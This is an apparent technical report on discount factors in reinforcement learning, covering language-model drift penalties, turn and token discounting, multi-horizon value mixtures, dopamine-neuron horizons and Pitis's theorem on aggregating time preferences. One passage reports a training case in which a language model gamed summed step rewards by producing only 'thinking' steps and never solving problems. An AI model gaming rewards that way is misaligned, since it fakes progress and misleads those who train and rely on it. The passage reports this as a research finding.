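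For a given policy, raising the safety critic's γ never lowers the estimated risk, so under this switching rule a longer horizon never weakens the safety drive, whereas it can in a summing agent. If a collision is certain in k steps, its estimated risk is γᵏ. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot can switch as early as 11 steps before the collision at γ = 0.9 and 119 steps before at γ = 0.99.

The earlier warning can make the robot overcautious. If the task policy has a 1% chance of failure at every step, its estimated risk is 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and 0.50 at γ = 0.99. With a threshold of 0.3, the task policy would stay in control at γ = 0.9 but never act at γ = 0.99. These examples are original calculations. The right γ depends on how much warning the escape policy needs.

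### Drift penalties and response length in language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action. A common setup gives one reward at the end of the response, such as 1 for a correct answer, and a small penalty at each token for drifting from the starting model. The penalty depends on how much more likely the current model is to choose that token than the starting model was, and it discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. Developers often use γ = 1, so the effective horizon is infinite and only the end of the response limits how many rewards and penalties are summed.

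Response length can then change the balance between the two rewards. Suppose the drift penalty averages 0.002 per token. A 100-token answer is correct 70% of the time, and a 500-token answer is correct 95% of the time:

| | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Expected final reward | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Total drift penalty | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Return at γ = 1 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

Training would favor the short answer, although the long one is right more often. The long answer's extra accuracy is worth 0.25 and it has 400 more tokens, so it would have the higher return only if the average penalty were below 0.000625 per token.

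A separate discount factor for the penalty could reverse the preference from the short answer to the long one. With γ = 0.99 for the penalty and γ = 1 for the final reward, the discounted penalties would be 0.13 for the short answer and 0.20 for the long one, giving returns of 0.57 and 0.75. If γ were 0.99 for both the penalty and the final reward, the long answer's final reward would shrink to less than 0.01.

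This example is original, and it simplifies by assuming a constant penalty. A long answer has a small total penalty if the starting model would have produced much the same text. The example shows how length can change the balance, but not how often this happens in practice.

### When step rewards add up

Some developers use a second model to score each step of a solution, in addition to or instead of the final answer. Cheng and colleagues point out in *Stop Summation* (2025) that when the return is the sum of these scores, its range grows with the number of steps. If each step earns 0.5 and γ = 1, a five-step solution has a return of 2.5 and a twenty-step solution has a return of 10, even if the extra steps add nothing. A discount factor of 0.9 would keep the return below 5, but it would also reduce the value of a correct final answer.

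Cheng and colleagues show the danger in a real training example, where summing raised the probability of steps labeled as thinking and lowered the probability of incorrect solution steps. The model learned to produce only thinking steps and never solve the problem. Length may not have been the only cause, because thinking steps also scored highly and the model could gain by producing more of them.

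The method replaces the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, so a solution that repeats steps scoring 0.5 is worth 0.5 whatever its length. To use this rule in ordinary training, the method transforms the step scores so that their sum is approximately the minimum. In the training example, this rule lowered the probability of every step, most of all the first incorrect one. The experiment supports changing how step rewards are combined, but it doesn't compare discount factors.

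### Turns and tokens

Discounting becomes more complicated when a language model acts over several turns, for example by operating a robot. In each turn, the model writes a response and the environment reacts. *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways to measure the delay before a reward, for models that take images as well as text. The delay can be counted in tokens, so that every word the model writes pushes later rewards further away, or in turns, so that a response counts as one action however long it is.

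Suppose a reward comes five turns from now. If γ = 0.999 per token, the reward is discounted to 0.78 of its original value when responses average 50 tokens and 0.14 when they average 400. The effective horizon is 20 turns in the first case and 2.5 in the second. If γ = 0.99 per turn, the reward is discounted to 0.95 in both cases. If a model starts writing longer responses during training, token discounting therefore gives later task rewards less weight, even though γ hasn't changed.

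*VAGEN* (2025) uses separate discount factors for turns and tokens. The algorithm first works backward through the turns and calculates, for each turn t,

surprise = rₜ + γ_turn × Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

advantage = surprise + γ_turn × λ_turn × (next turn's advantage)

Here V is the estimated value at a turn boundary, and λ_turn, a number from 0 to 1, controls how far the effect of later surprises spreads backward. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which adopts the method, describes the next stage, in which the algorithm starts from the turn's advantage and works backward through the tokens of each response with a second pair of settings, γ_token and λ_token.

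The first token of a 200-token response receives about 14% of the turn's advantage through this backward pass if the product of γ_token and λ_token is 0.99, and all of it if the product is 1. The token settings therefore control how credit spreads within a response, while γ_turn controls how much rewards from later turns count.

*ERA* (2025) compared ways of estimating advantages on EB-ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks:

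| Advantage estimates | Success rate |
|---|---|
| By token | 58.8% |
| By turn and then by token, as in *VAGEN* | 60.4% |
| By turn only | 65.2% |

The methods ranked in the same order on robot manipulation tasks, although the paper gives the turn-only method's average as 48.3% in its table and 43.9% in its text. These results favor treating a whole response as one action. They don't isolate the effect of discounting, because the methods also differ in where the model estimates values. *ERA* attributes the small size of the two-level method's benefit to the fact that it still relies on token-level values.

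*VETTA* (2026) also uses separate γ and λ values for turns and tokens, but it calculates both advantages from the same reward. Adding them would count the response's overall success or failure twice, so *VETTA* takes the overall credit for a response from the turn-level estimate and uses the token-level estimate only to adjust how much credit each token gets relative to the others.

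## What does an agent gain from valuing one reward over several horizons?

The agents in the last section mostly paired each reward with its own discount factor, γ. An agent can also learn several values for the same reward, using learners that differ only in γ.

The benefit depends on how the agent uses the values. Adding them with fixed weights changes the agent's time preference, which also changes how much the drive influences other drives. Other designs keep the original time preference and use the extra values only to learn faster.

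### How mixing horizons changes time preference

Suppose the rabbit's food module learns one value with γ = 0.9 and another with γ = 0.99, then averages them. A meal t steps away counts for 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ + 0.5 × 0.99ᵗ. With discount factors γ₁, γ₂, … and mixing weights c₁, c₂, …, a reward t steps away counts for

d(t) = c₁γ₁ᵗ + c₂γ₂ᵗ + c₃γ₃ᵗ + …

Unlike two drives with different discount factors, one reward valued at two horizons has a single discount function when the two values are added, although that function isn't exponential. Fedus and colleagues prove this for a continuous range of discount factors, provided that all the values are for the same policy.

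The mixing weights therefore set the agent's time preference. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after ten steps, the agent waits if the patient value (γ = 0.99) has more than about 27% of the weight.

At long delays, the discount function d(t) follows the most patient value in the mixture, even if that value has a small weight. With equal weights, the patient value supplies half of d(t) for an immediate reward, 72% at ten steps and 99% at fifty. With only 1% of the weight, it still supplies more than half of d(t) from 49 steps on.

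The survival reading of γ explains why. Equal weights suit an agent that thinks the process is equally likely to have a 10% or a 1% chance of ending at each step. The chance of lasting fifty steps is about 1 in 200 at the higher risk and 61% at the lower, so a process that has lasted that long almost certainly has the lower risk.

A mixture also averages the action gaps, which matters when the drive competes with other drives. By the wrong-step formula, an equal mixture has a gap of 0.066 when the goal is 5 steps away and 0.0065 when it is 50 steps away. A single γ of 0.945, which discounts the first step by the same amount, has similar gaps of 0.081 and 0.0063. At 100 steps, however, the mixture's gap is about ten times that of the single γ. A drive valued over several horizons can keep some influence over a wider range of distances, although at any given distance some single horizon would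 give it more.

### Splitting a long horizon without changing it

Romoff and colleagues combine several horizons without changing the time preference. Their method, TD(Δ), learns one value at a short horizon and then only the differences between successive horizons. TD stands for temporal difference, the family of methods that update an estimate from the next state's estimate.

With two discount factors, let V_short and V_long be the values of a state under the same policy, and let W be the difference between them, V_long − V_short. If s′ is the next state, the two values satisfy

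V_short(s) = E[r + γ_short V_short(s′)]

V_long(s) = E[r + γ_long V_long(s′)]

where E stands for the expected value. Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the reward. Writing V_long(s′) as V_short(s′) + W(s′) then gives

W(s) = E[(γ_long − γ_short) V_short(s′) + γ_long W(s′)]

This equation has the same form as an ordinary value equation with discount factor γ_long, except that a fraction of the short-horizon value replaces the reward. For a steady reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the two values are 10 and 100, so W should be 100 − 10 = 90. The equation gives the same result, 0.09 × 10 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.

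With more horizons, each difference builds on the one before, and the intermediate values cancel when the agent adds the pieces:

V₀ + (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) = V₂

The total is the value at the longest horizon, so the drive's action gaps are the same as if the agent had learned that value directly. This holds only for an unweighted sum. If a designer halved W's weight in the two-horizon case, the result would be the average of V_short and V_long, which is the mixture described earlier.

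Romoff and colleagues show that splitting the value estimate by horizon can also have no effect on learning. For linear value functions, if every piece has the same learning rate and matching settings, the pieces add up to the ordinary estimate after every update. The advantage comes from treating the pieces differently, such as by varying how many actual rewards an update counts before it relies on an estimate of the rest. Counting more rewards makes the update noisier, but counting fewer makes it depend more on an estimate that may be wrong. A piece with a ten-step horizon needs only about ten rewards, while one with a hundred-step horizon can use a hundred.

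One test of TD(Δ) used PPO on nine Atari games, with a longest horizon of 100 steps and shorter ones that halved each time. A control had the same number of value outputs but did not separate them by horizon. TD(Δ) scored significantly higher in Q\*bert, Ms. Pac-Man and Hero. In Hero, it averaged about 29,100 points, against 23,500 for the control and 21,000 for ordinary PPO. It did worse in Wizard of Wor and in Zaxxon, where it scored only about 400 points, against 7,400 for ordinary PPO.

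Rewards arrive about once per 100 steps in those last two games, and about 12 or 13 times per 100 steps in the three that improved most. Romoff and colleagues suggest that the short-horizon pieces can distort the longer ones when rewards are rare. Raising the shortest horizon brought performance back to about the level of ordinary PPO. Since the policy always used the full 100-step value, a change in time preference can't explain either the gains or the losses.

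### Hyperbolic discounting from exponential values

Fedus and colleagues, by contrast, change the time preference on purpose. People and many animals seem to discount hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1+kt) of its full value, for some positive k. The value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. An agent with such preferences may change its plans as a reward gets closer.

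Standard methods such as Q-learning depend on discounting by the same factor at every step, so they can't learn hyperbolic values directly. But a hyperbola is itself a mixture of exponentials. The simplest case gives every γ from 0 to 1 the same weight:

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1+t)

For other values of k, the weight on each γ is (1/k)γ^(1/k−1). Multiplying by γᵗ and integrating gives

(1/k) ∫₀¹ γ^(1/k−1+t) dγ = (1/k)/(1/k+t) = 1/(1+kt)

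Like the equal weights in the two-value mixture, these weights follow from a belief about risk. An agent that is unsure of the risk but considers small risks more likely than large ones can describe this belief by an exponential distribution. If the distribution has mean k, the agent should discount by 1/(1+kt).

The table compares four discount functions. The hyperbola has k = 0.05.

| Delay in steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Equal mixture of the two | Hyperbola |
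|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.667 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.605 | 0.305 | 0.286 |
| 200 | 0.000 | 0.134 | 0.067 | 0.091 |
| 500 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.038 |

Two exponentials approximate the hyperbola fairly well for the first fifty steps. At 500 steps the hyperbola is more than ten times as large as this approximation, because it combines exponentials with discount factors arbitrarily close to 1. It falls so slowly that a steady, unending reward would have infinite value. Fedus and colleagues avoid this by considering only tasks that end.

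A real agent can learn values for only finitely many discount factors, so its discounting still becomes exponential at long delays. In the Pathworld test, an agent chooses one of several paths, and longer paths lead to larger rewards. Each episode has a different, hidden risk of death per step. When the highest γ was 0.999, the agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002. The error rose to 0.233 with γ capped at 0.99, and to 1.638 with γ capped at 0.95.

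The smallest error for a single exponential was 0.566. But an agent with γ = 0.975 still picked the best path, so the hyperbola's better estimates didn't improve the one decision the agent had to make. The hyperbola's advantage also depended on the agent's belief about the risk. Its error was 0.493 when k was twice as large as it should have been, and 0.814 when k was half as large, which is worse than the best single exponential. When the true risk followed a uniform distribution with the same mean, a single γ of 0.975 did almost as well as the hyperbola, with an error of 0.266 compared with 0.235.

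Q-learning values for different horizons may describe different policies, which would be a problem in most tasks. In Pathworld the agent makes only one decision, so the policies can't diverge afterward.

### The gain that didn't come from time preference

Fedus and colleagues then added ten discount factors, up to 0.99, to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. The new agent chose actions by its hyperbolic values and beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 Atari games. To find out why, they trained a second agent that learned the same ten values but acted only on the one with the highest γ, and it did nearly as well.

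The improvement therefore came mainly from learning the extra values rather than from acting on them. All ten heads share the network's lower layers, so predicting rewards over several horizons can help those layers learn useful features. Researchers call such extra predictions an auxiliary task.

In the published scores for 60 games, with only three runs per game, the second agent beats Rainbow on 39, loses on 18 and ties on three. It scored about 65,000 in Seaquest, compared with Rainbow's 11,800, but only 900 in Private Eye, compared with Rainbow's 21,600. The extra heads also worked poorly with Rainbow's method of choosing which past experiences to replay. That method favored experiences with a large average prediction error across all ten heads, and early results suggested that using only the longest horizon's error would be better.

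A modular agent could use this auxiliary task without changing the balance between its drives, as long as each drive still acted on only one of its values. The balance could still shift if some drives' estimates improved more than others'.

### What several values reveal about a reward

An agent can also use a reward's values at two horizons to work out its size and delay, which it can't do from one value alone. A value of 0.70 at γ = 0.9 could mean a reward of 0.70 now or a reward of 2 in ten steps. If the value at γ = 0.99 is 1.81, only the second is possible. The ratio of the two values is (0.9/0.99)ᵗ, where t is the delay, whatever the size of the reward. The agent can therefore calculate the delay from the ratio, then the size from the delay and either value.

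*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, by Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), uses a simple track with one reward to test what an agent gains from several discount factors. The agent first learns the starting state's value at one, two or three discount factors. A separate network then uses these values to answer questions about the reward. With discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, the network could predict when the reward would arrive, regardless of the reward's size. This worked even before the agent had finished learning the values, because values that start at similar levels and are learned at similar speeds stay in roughly the right proportions to each other.

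This information can also improve decisions. A 2023 preprint of the paper describes a maze with two forks and small random rewards along the way. One large reward lies far from the first fork and another lies close to the second. After limited experience, long-horizon values were more accurate at the first fork, while short-horizon values were more accurate at the second because they gave less weight to the random rewards farther on. Masset and colleagues found that the network chose correctly 94% of the time with two discount factors and 83% with one.

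In these tests, the agent feeds the values into a second learner instead of adding them up. The reward that trains that learner therefore determines the agent's time preference, rather than the horizons.

### Choosing among policies with different horizons

An agent can also keep the horizons separate and choose among the policies they produce. In the Average Reward Independent Gamma Ensemble, proposed by Reinke, Uchibe and Doya in 2017, each learner has its own γ and learns its own policy for the same reward. The agent then follows the policy with the highest average reward per step.

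As an illustration, suppose an agent can repeatedly travel to one of three goals. They are worth 1, 10 and 12, and take 2, 12 and 40 steps to reach:

| γ | Goal chosen | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 after 2 steps | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10 after 12 steps | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 10 after 12 steps | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 12 after 40 steps | 0.30 |

Each learner here values a single trip. The ensemble would use the policy learned with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.99. The learner with the highest discount factor has the worst policy, because it takes 28 extra steps to gain 2 more points. The larger Q-values at long horizons don't bias the choice, since the agent compares actual rewards per step.

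Selection works here because all the learners have the same reward, which lets the agent judge their policies by a common score. Drives with different rewards have no such score unless the designer supplies one, as Simpkins and Isbell did for their arbitrator.

### A gate that learns which horizon to use

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn its mixing weights. One of their examples shows why an intermediate horizon can be best. Going left gives a reward of 10 immediately. Going right gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

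Their main experiments take place on grids, where they compared ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. In one test, the agent had to collect 40 rewards arranged in two clusters. A horizon of 16 steps worked best when the clusters were compact, and 32 steps worked best when the rewards were more spread out. Three further tasks also favored different horizons:

| Task | Points available | Best effective horizon |
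|---|---|---|
| Foraging: collect 40 scattered items | 40 | 16 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching: find one goal, avoid small penalties | 40 | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four rooms: reach a jackpot before it disappears, then collect eight small rewards | 36 + 4 | 128 steps |

The adaptive agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each discount factor. A small network, the gate, takes the state as input and assigns each table a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values. A version of Sarsa updates every table from the combined agent's behavior, so all the tables evaluate the same policy.

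To train the gate, the agent compares the weighted sum Q_mix with an undiscounted target, which is the reward plus the expected Q_mix at the next step. If δ is the target minus the present Q_mix, each table's score changes in proportion to

δ × wᵢ × (Qᵢ − Q_mix)

where wᵢ is the table's weight. When the target is higher than the mixture, weight moves toward tables with larger Q-values. When the target is lower, weight moves toward tables with smaller ones.

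Samiei and colleagues trained the agent on the three tasks in sequence, for 4,000 episodes each, and repeated this with ten random seeds. It scored between 36 and 40 points in every run, about as well as the best fixed discount factors. In the four rooms it always reached the jackpot but often missed some of the small rewards.

The evidence that the gate finds good horizons is weaker. In foraging, it put most of its weight on discount factors that had done well on their own. In goal reaching, it did so for eight of the ten seeds, but seven of the ten discount factors had done well there, so a random choice would often have succeeded too. In the four rooms, the paper describes nine of the ten seeds. The gate settled on a good discount factor in four of them and favored worse ones in the other five.

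The agent still reached the jackpot in all of these runs, sometimes when a single learner with the same γ had failed. Samiei and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixture learns something beyond the best horizon. However, the agent's tables had already been trained on the two earlier tasks, and the four-room task combines elements of both, so values carried over from that training could account for some of the success.

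The comparison covers only fixed discount factors, so it doesn't show how the gate performs against other adaptive methods or a plain average of the ten tables. The experimenters also helped the agent adapt by resetting its exploration and learning rate at each task change and choosing a starting learning rate for each task.

### Does the size of the values affect the gate?

The gate's update uses the Q-values without rescaling them, so changing the units of reward changes how fast the gate moves. Long horizons usually produce larger Q-values. Suppose a gate has two tables, at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, and receives a steady reward of 1. The values are 10 and 100. With equal weights, the mixture is 55 and the undiscounted target is 56, so the error is 1. The update raises the γ = 0.99 table's score by 22.5 times the learning rate and lowers the other's by the same amount. If the reward were 0.1,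 both the error and the difference between the values would be a tenth as large, so the update would be a hundred times smaller.

The gate's weights also don't measure how much each horizon influences the action, because the action gaps differ in size. In the earlier example of a lasting change of 0.1 per step, the gap is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 1 at γ = 0.9. If the gate gave the γ = 0.99 table a weight of 0.1 and the γ = 0.9 table a weight of 0.9, they would contribute 1.0 and 0.9 to the total gap. The long horizon would contribute more, although a plot of the weights would suggest that the agent was acting on the short one.

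Even if all the values had the same scale, the training target could still favor a horizon that performs poorly. The target is undiscounted, so exact values at γ = 1 would match it perfectly. If the gate included this discount factor, as the fixed comparisons did, it could reduce its expected error to zero by putting all its weight there, even though γ = 1 did badly in foraging and goal reaching. Samiei and colleagues prove that the gate finds the best horizon, but they assume that the table with the best horizon also has the smallest error. In practice, the gate may have chosen shorter horizons because of errors in the long-horizon tables or the details of training.

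These problems would probably be worse for a gate that chose between drives, because separate drives have no natural common target. Here every table predicts the same reward, so the undiscounted total is a natural target for all of them.

### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

Animals may learn over several horizons too. Many dopamine neurons seem to signal the difference between expected and actual reward, the same kind of error that drives temporal-difference learning. Masset and colleagues measured how strongly individual neurons in mice discount a delayed reward.

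Four odors signaled to mice that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds, with one odor for each delay. A neuron with a short horizon should respond strongly only to the odor for the shortest delay, while one with a long horizon should also respond to the odors for longer delays. Across the 50 neurons from eight mice in the main analysis, estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. With a discount factor one standard deviation below the average, water 3.75 seconds away would be worth about 2% of its immediate value, compared with about 38% at one standard deviation above.

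Exponential discounting fitted the responses of individual neurons better than hyperbolic discounting. Masset and colleagues propose that an animal's roughly hyperbolic preferences could arise from combining the signals of neurons with different exponential discount rates, much as Fedus and colleagues combine exponentially discounted values to produce hyperbolic discounting.

They also recorded 90 neurons in 13 mice as a virtual corridor moved past and led to water after about seven seconds. The average discount factor in this task was 0.42 per second. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated in each task had a correlation of 0.45, so a neuron's horizon seems to be at least partly a stable property of the cell.

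Ordinary temporal-difference learning keeps only an average of discounted future reward. The model in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) instead learns how likely each combination of reward size and delay is, as Sousa (2024) explains in an earlier thesis. The paper's supplement lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six animals. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found that horizons were longest in the ventral part of the striatum, a brain region that receives dopamine signals, and shortest in the dorsolateral part.

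Water was the only reward in Masset and colleagues' two tasks, so the neurons differed in how they discounted one reward. These results therefore don't show that competing drives have their own horizons. The model fit the corridor data about equally well whether it gave each neuron its own value function or had all of them share one, so the recordings also don't establish that the brain stores a separate value for each horizon.

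Researchers also don't know how the brain weights the horizons when it chooses an action. The neurons' discount factors didn't correlate with how the mice licked in anticipation of water, which the study used to measure discounting in behavior. To learn whether drives differ in horizon, researchers would need to record the same neurons while an animal anticipated two kinds of outcome, such as water and an unpleasant puff of air, at several delays.

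## Can drives with different horizons be combined into one consistent value?

An agent that adds the returns of two drives with different discount factors can make plans that it later abandons.

### Work and play

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that either works or plays at each step. Playing brings the play drive a reward of 0.5, and this drive has γ = 0.5. Working brings the work drive 0.3, and this drive has γ = 0.9. The environment has only one state, so no choice affects what the agent can do later. The agent adds the two returns with equal weights:

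| Plan | Play return | Work return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same plans with the same totals, so it puts off work again. If it replans at every step, it plays forever and gets 1.00, the lowest total in the table. (Working once and then playing forever would be even worse, at 0.80.)

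The agent switches from preferring work to preferring play because the play reward loses value faster with delay. Today, it values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27. When tomorrow comes, it values playing at 0.5 and working at 0.3.

A summing agent made of Sarsa or Q-learning modules reaches the same outcome without planning. Each choice changes only the immediate rewards, so the play drive's action gap of 0.5 outweighs the work drive's gap of 0.3 at every step.

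No policy that depends only on the current state can earn 3.20, because the state never changes. The best such policy is to work forever, which earns 3.00. Choosing at random between work and play earns between 1.00 and 3.00. The agent needs memory to play once and then stop.

### The impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that the problem isn't limited to adding returns with equal weights. No method of combining the drives' preferences can meet all of these conditions:

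- **Expected utility.** The agent can rank all prospects without cycles, and it ranks uncertain ones by their average value. (A prospect is a starting state together with a policy.)
- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent's preference today between two courses of action that start tomorrow is the same as its preference tomorrow.
- **Pareto indifference.** If every drive is indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent.
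- **Unrestricted domain.** The method works for any set of drives that individually satisfy the first two conditions.
- **Sensitivity.** Every drive can make a difference to the combined preference.

The theorem also requires at least three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

The expected-utility condition ensures that numerical values can represent the agent's preferences. With dynamic consistency, each value equals a reward plus γ times the value of what comes next. Under Pareto indifference, the agent's value must then be a weighted sum of the drives' values plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. The economist John Harsanyi proved this in 1955. Sensitivity ensures that no weight is zero.

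Now take two futures, A and B, that both follow the same first action. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which the two drives value A above B once that action is over, and let γ_c be the discount factor of the combined agent. Before the action, there are two ways to calculate how much more the agent values A. Discounting each drive's difference and then adding gives

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

Adding first and then discounting gives

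γ_c(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The two results must be equal for every pair of futures. If only the second drive is indifferent, D₂ is zero and the equation reduces to γ₁ = γ_c. If only the first drive is indifferent, it reduces to γ₂ = γ_c. Both cases can arise because the domain is unrestricted, so the drives must have the same discount factor.

In the work-and-play example, let A be playing tomorrow and B be working tomorrow, with the same choices after that. D is 0.5 for the play drive and −0.3 for the work drive. The first expression is then 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02 and the second is 0.2γ_c, so no positive γ_c makes them equal.

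If the drives share a discount factor, a weighted sum meets all the conditions. This matches the earlier result that Q-values with a common γ add exactly. Pitis extends the impossibility result to agents that choose with softmax probabilities, but on practical grounds, not as a claim about what is rational.

### Which condition could a designer give up?

Critics of expected utility often object to its independence axiom, which says that mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. Suppose the agent can give a reward to either of two drives and is indifferent between them. Under independence, it must also be indifferent between choosing a drive itself and tossing a coin, although a designer who cares about fairness might prefer the coin toss. But the work-and-play agent never faces a random outcome, so a different attitude to risk wouldn't stop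 it from procrastinating.

Dynamic consistency is more open to challenge, and Pitis makes a strong case against relying on it over long periods. Preferences change, and an agent that must always honor its original ones can't adapt.

A designer who drops it still must decide how the agent should act when its present and future preferences conflict. One approach treats the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and looks for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player's choice is best given what later players will do. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) uses this idea for agents with a single discount factor that changes over time.

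In the work-and-play example, foresight again helps only if the players have memory. If they consider only the current state, each one gains 0.2 by playing, whatever the later players do. If they can remember the past, they can work as long as everyone has worked and play forever once anyone has played. A player who skips work under this rule gets 1.00 instead of 3.00, so nobody skips. This calculation is original to this report.

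Pitis notes that Harsanyi's theorem requires all parties to use the same probabilities. Q-learning modules don't, because each computes its values as if its own preferences will determine every action from the next step on. Their agreement can therefore be a poor guide to the combined value, even though Pareto indifference seems harmless because an indifferent drive loses nothing either way. This objection disappears if all the modules evaluate the same policy. A designer can also override the drives' time preferences by giving them one discount factor, which the next section examines.

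The unrestricted domain may be the easiest condition to question, because a designer needs a method for one particular set of drives, not for every possible set. If working brought a reward of 0.6, it would be worth more than playing at every delay, and the agent would work from the first step and never switch. In this repeated choice, the reversal happens only if the impatient drive has the larger immediate reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every agent with unequal horizons is inconsistent. But a designer who relies on this exception has to check the actual drives, which could be hard in a complex environment.

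Giving up sensitivity helps little, because all drives with nonzero weights would still need the same discount factor. If two drives had different discount factors, the agent would have to ignore one of them.

### Weights that change over time

Pitis keeps all the listed conditions and gives up an unstated one, that preferences depend on the present state but not on how the agent reached it. The weights can then change from step to step. In the proof, the weights in the second expression become the next step's weights, and the two expressions agree if

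next weight = present weight × γ/γ_c

where γ is the drive's own discount factor. Because γ_c is the same for every drive, the balance between drives depends only on multiplying each weight by that drive's γ after every step.

In the example, both weights start at 1. If γ_c is 1, they fall to 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after one step. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, as it had planned.

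| Steps since the start | Play weight ÷ work weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.003 |

After ten steps, playing would be worthwhile only if it brought more than 350 times the reward of working. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the patient drive comes to dominate more slowly. The impatient drive's relative weight is 0.39 after ten steps and 0.0085 after fifty. These weights are the inverses of the ratios for delayed rewards, 2.6 and 117, because the agent still values each reward as it did at the first step.

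The combined reward is no longer Markovian. It depends on more than the current state and action, since the same act of playing counts for less later on. With constant discount factors, the agent only needs to know how much time has passed, although Pitis explains this as a need to keep track of past play. The agent's weights on the second day would be the same whether it had worked or played on the first.

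Pitis also allows a drive's discount factor to depend on the state or action. The agent must then store more than the time, but one extra number per drive is enough. This number is the running product of that drive's discount factors, each divided by γ_c. Storing the whole history instead could make the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the history.

Sarsa modules would need this information too, because the agent's choices now depend on the weights. A work module that couldn't observe the weights or the time would average over the playing step and the working steps as if they were the same situation.

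The theorem doesn't determine γ_c. Pitis suggests setting it to the highest individual discount factor, or choosing it so that the weights always sum to 1. With the second method and equal starting weights, γ_c is 0.70 at the first step, 0.76 at the second and 0.90 after ten. Changing γ_c scales both weights equally, so it doesn't affect which action the agent prefers at a given moment, but it does affect how values compare across different histories. Pitis leaves the choice open as a normative question. The designer must also choose the starting weights, since the theorem allows any.

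### Why the first moment rules

These weights make the agent consistent by having its preferences at the first step determine every later choice. If two otherwise identical agents are in the same state, the one that has just started will play and the one that started ten steps ago will work, only because their clocks started at different times. An agent that learns in episodes could restart its clock at the beginning of each episode, but an agent that runs continuously has no obvious starting point.

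A designer could try to treat all steps equally by choosing the fixed policy with the best average value, which is to work forever. Pitis objects that playing once, at the first step, would raise that step's value from 3.00 to 3.20 and leave every later step's value at 3.00. But taking this gain means favoring the first step over the others. Economists had already proved that treating generations equally conflicts in general with the Pareto principle that a change should go ahead if it benefits someone and harms nobody.

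One compromise is to reset the weights every N steps, so the agent plays once every N steps and works the rest of the time. Pitis prefers another, called historical discounting, which gradually forgets the old weights. If both drives start with a weight of 1, the update is

next weight = η × (present weight × γ/γ_c) + (1−η) × starting weight

The setting η (eta) ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the agent keeps its first plan forever, and at 0 it makes a new plan at every step.

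To test this, Pitis changes the agent's preferences during the run. Over the first ten steps, a new drive gradually replaces the play drive. It has γ = 0.9 and rewards playing only if the agent hasn't played recently. The last column gives the value of the resulting behavior by the first step's preferences:

| η | Behavior | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
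| 0.50 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.90, the value measured from the first step is 97% of the highest possible, and the agent still adopts the new preference after 15 steps. The loss is small because discounting from the first step gives little weight to the period when the agent departs from its plan.

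This calculation covers one small problem and requires an assumption about γ_c. That assumption can change the agent's behavior here because historical discounting adds the old weights to fresh ones, so their scale matters. In the original example, with η = 0.65 and no change in preferences, a γ_c of 0.9 makes the play drive's weight settle at 0.55 times the work drive's, and the agent eventually works forever. If γ_c is 1, the ratio settles at 0.61 and the agent plays forever. The threshold between the two behaviors is 0.6, the ratio of the two rewards.

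### How the most patient drive takes over

Feinberg and Shwartz studied sums of rewards with different discount factors in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994). They asked which policy gives the highest total as valued at the start, but did not ask whether the agent would still agree with that policy later.

They showed that in some problems with finitely many states and actions, every stationary policy (one that ignores the time) falls short of the best total by at least some fixed amount. In the work-and-play example, the shortfall is 0.2. They also proved that every problem with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends on the time only up to some step N and is stationary from then on.

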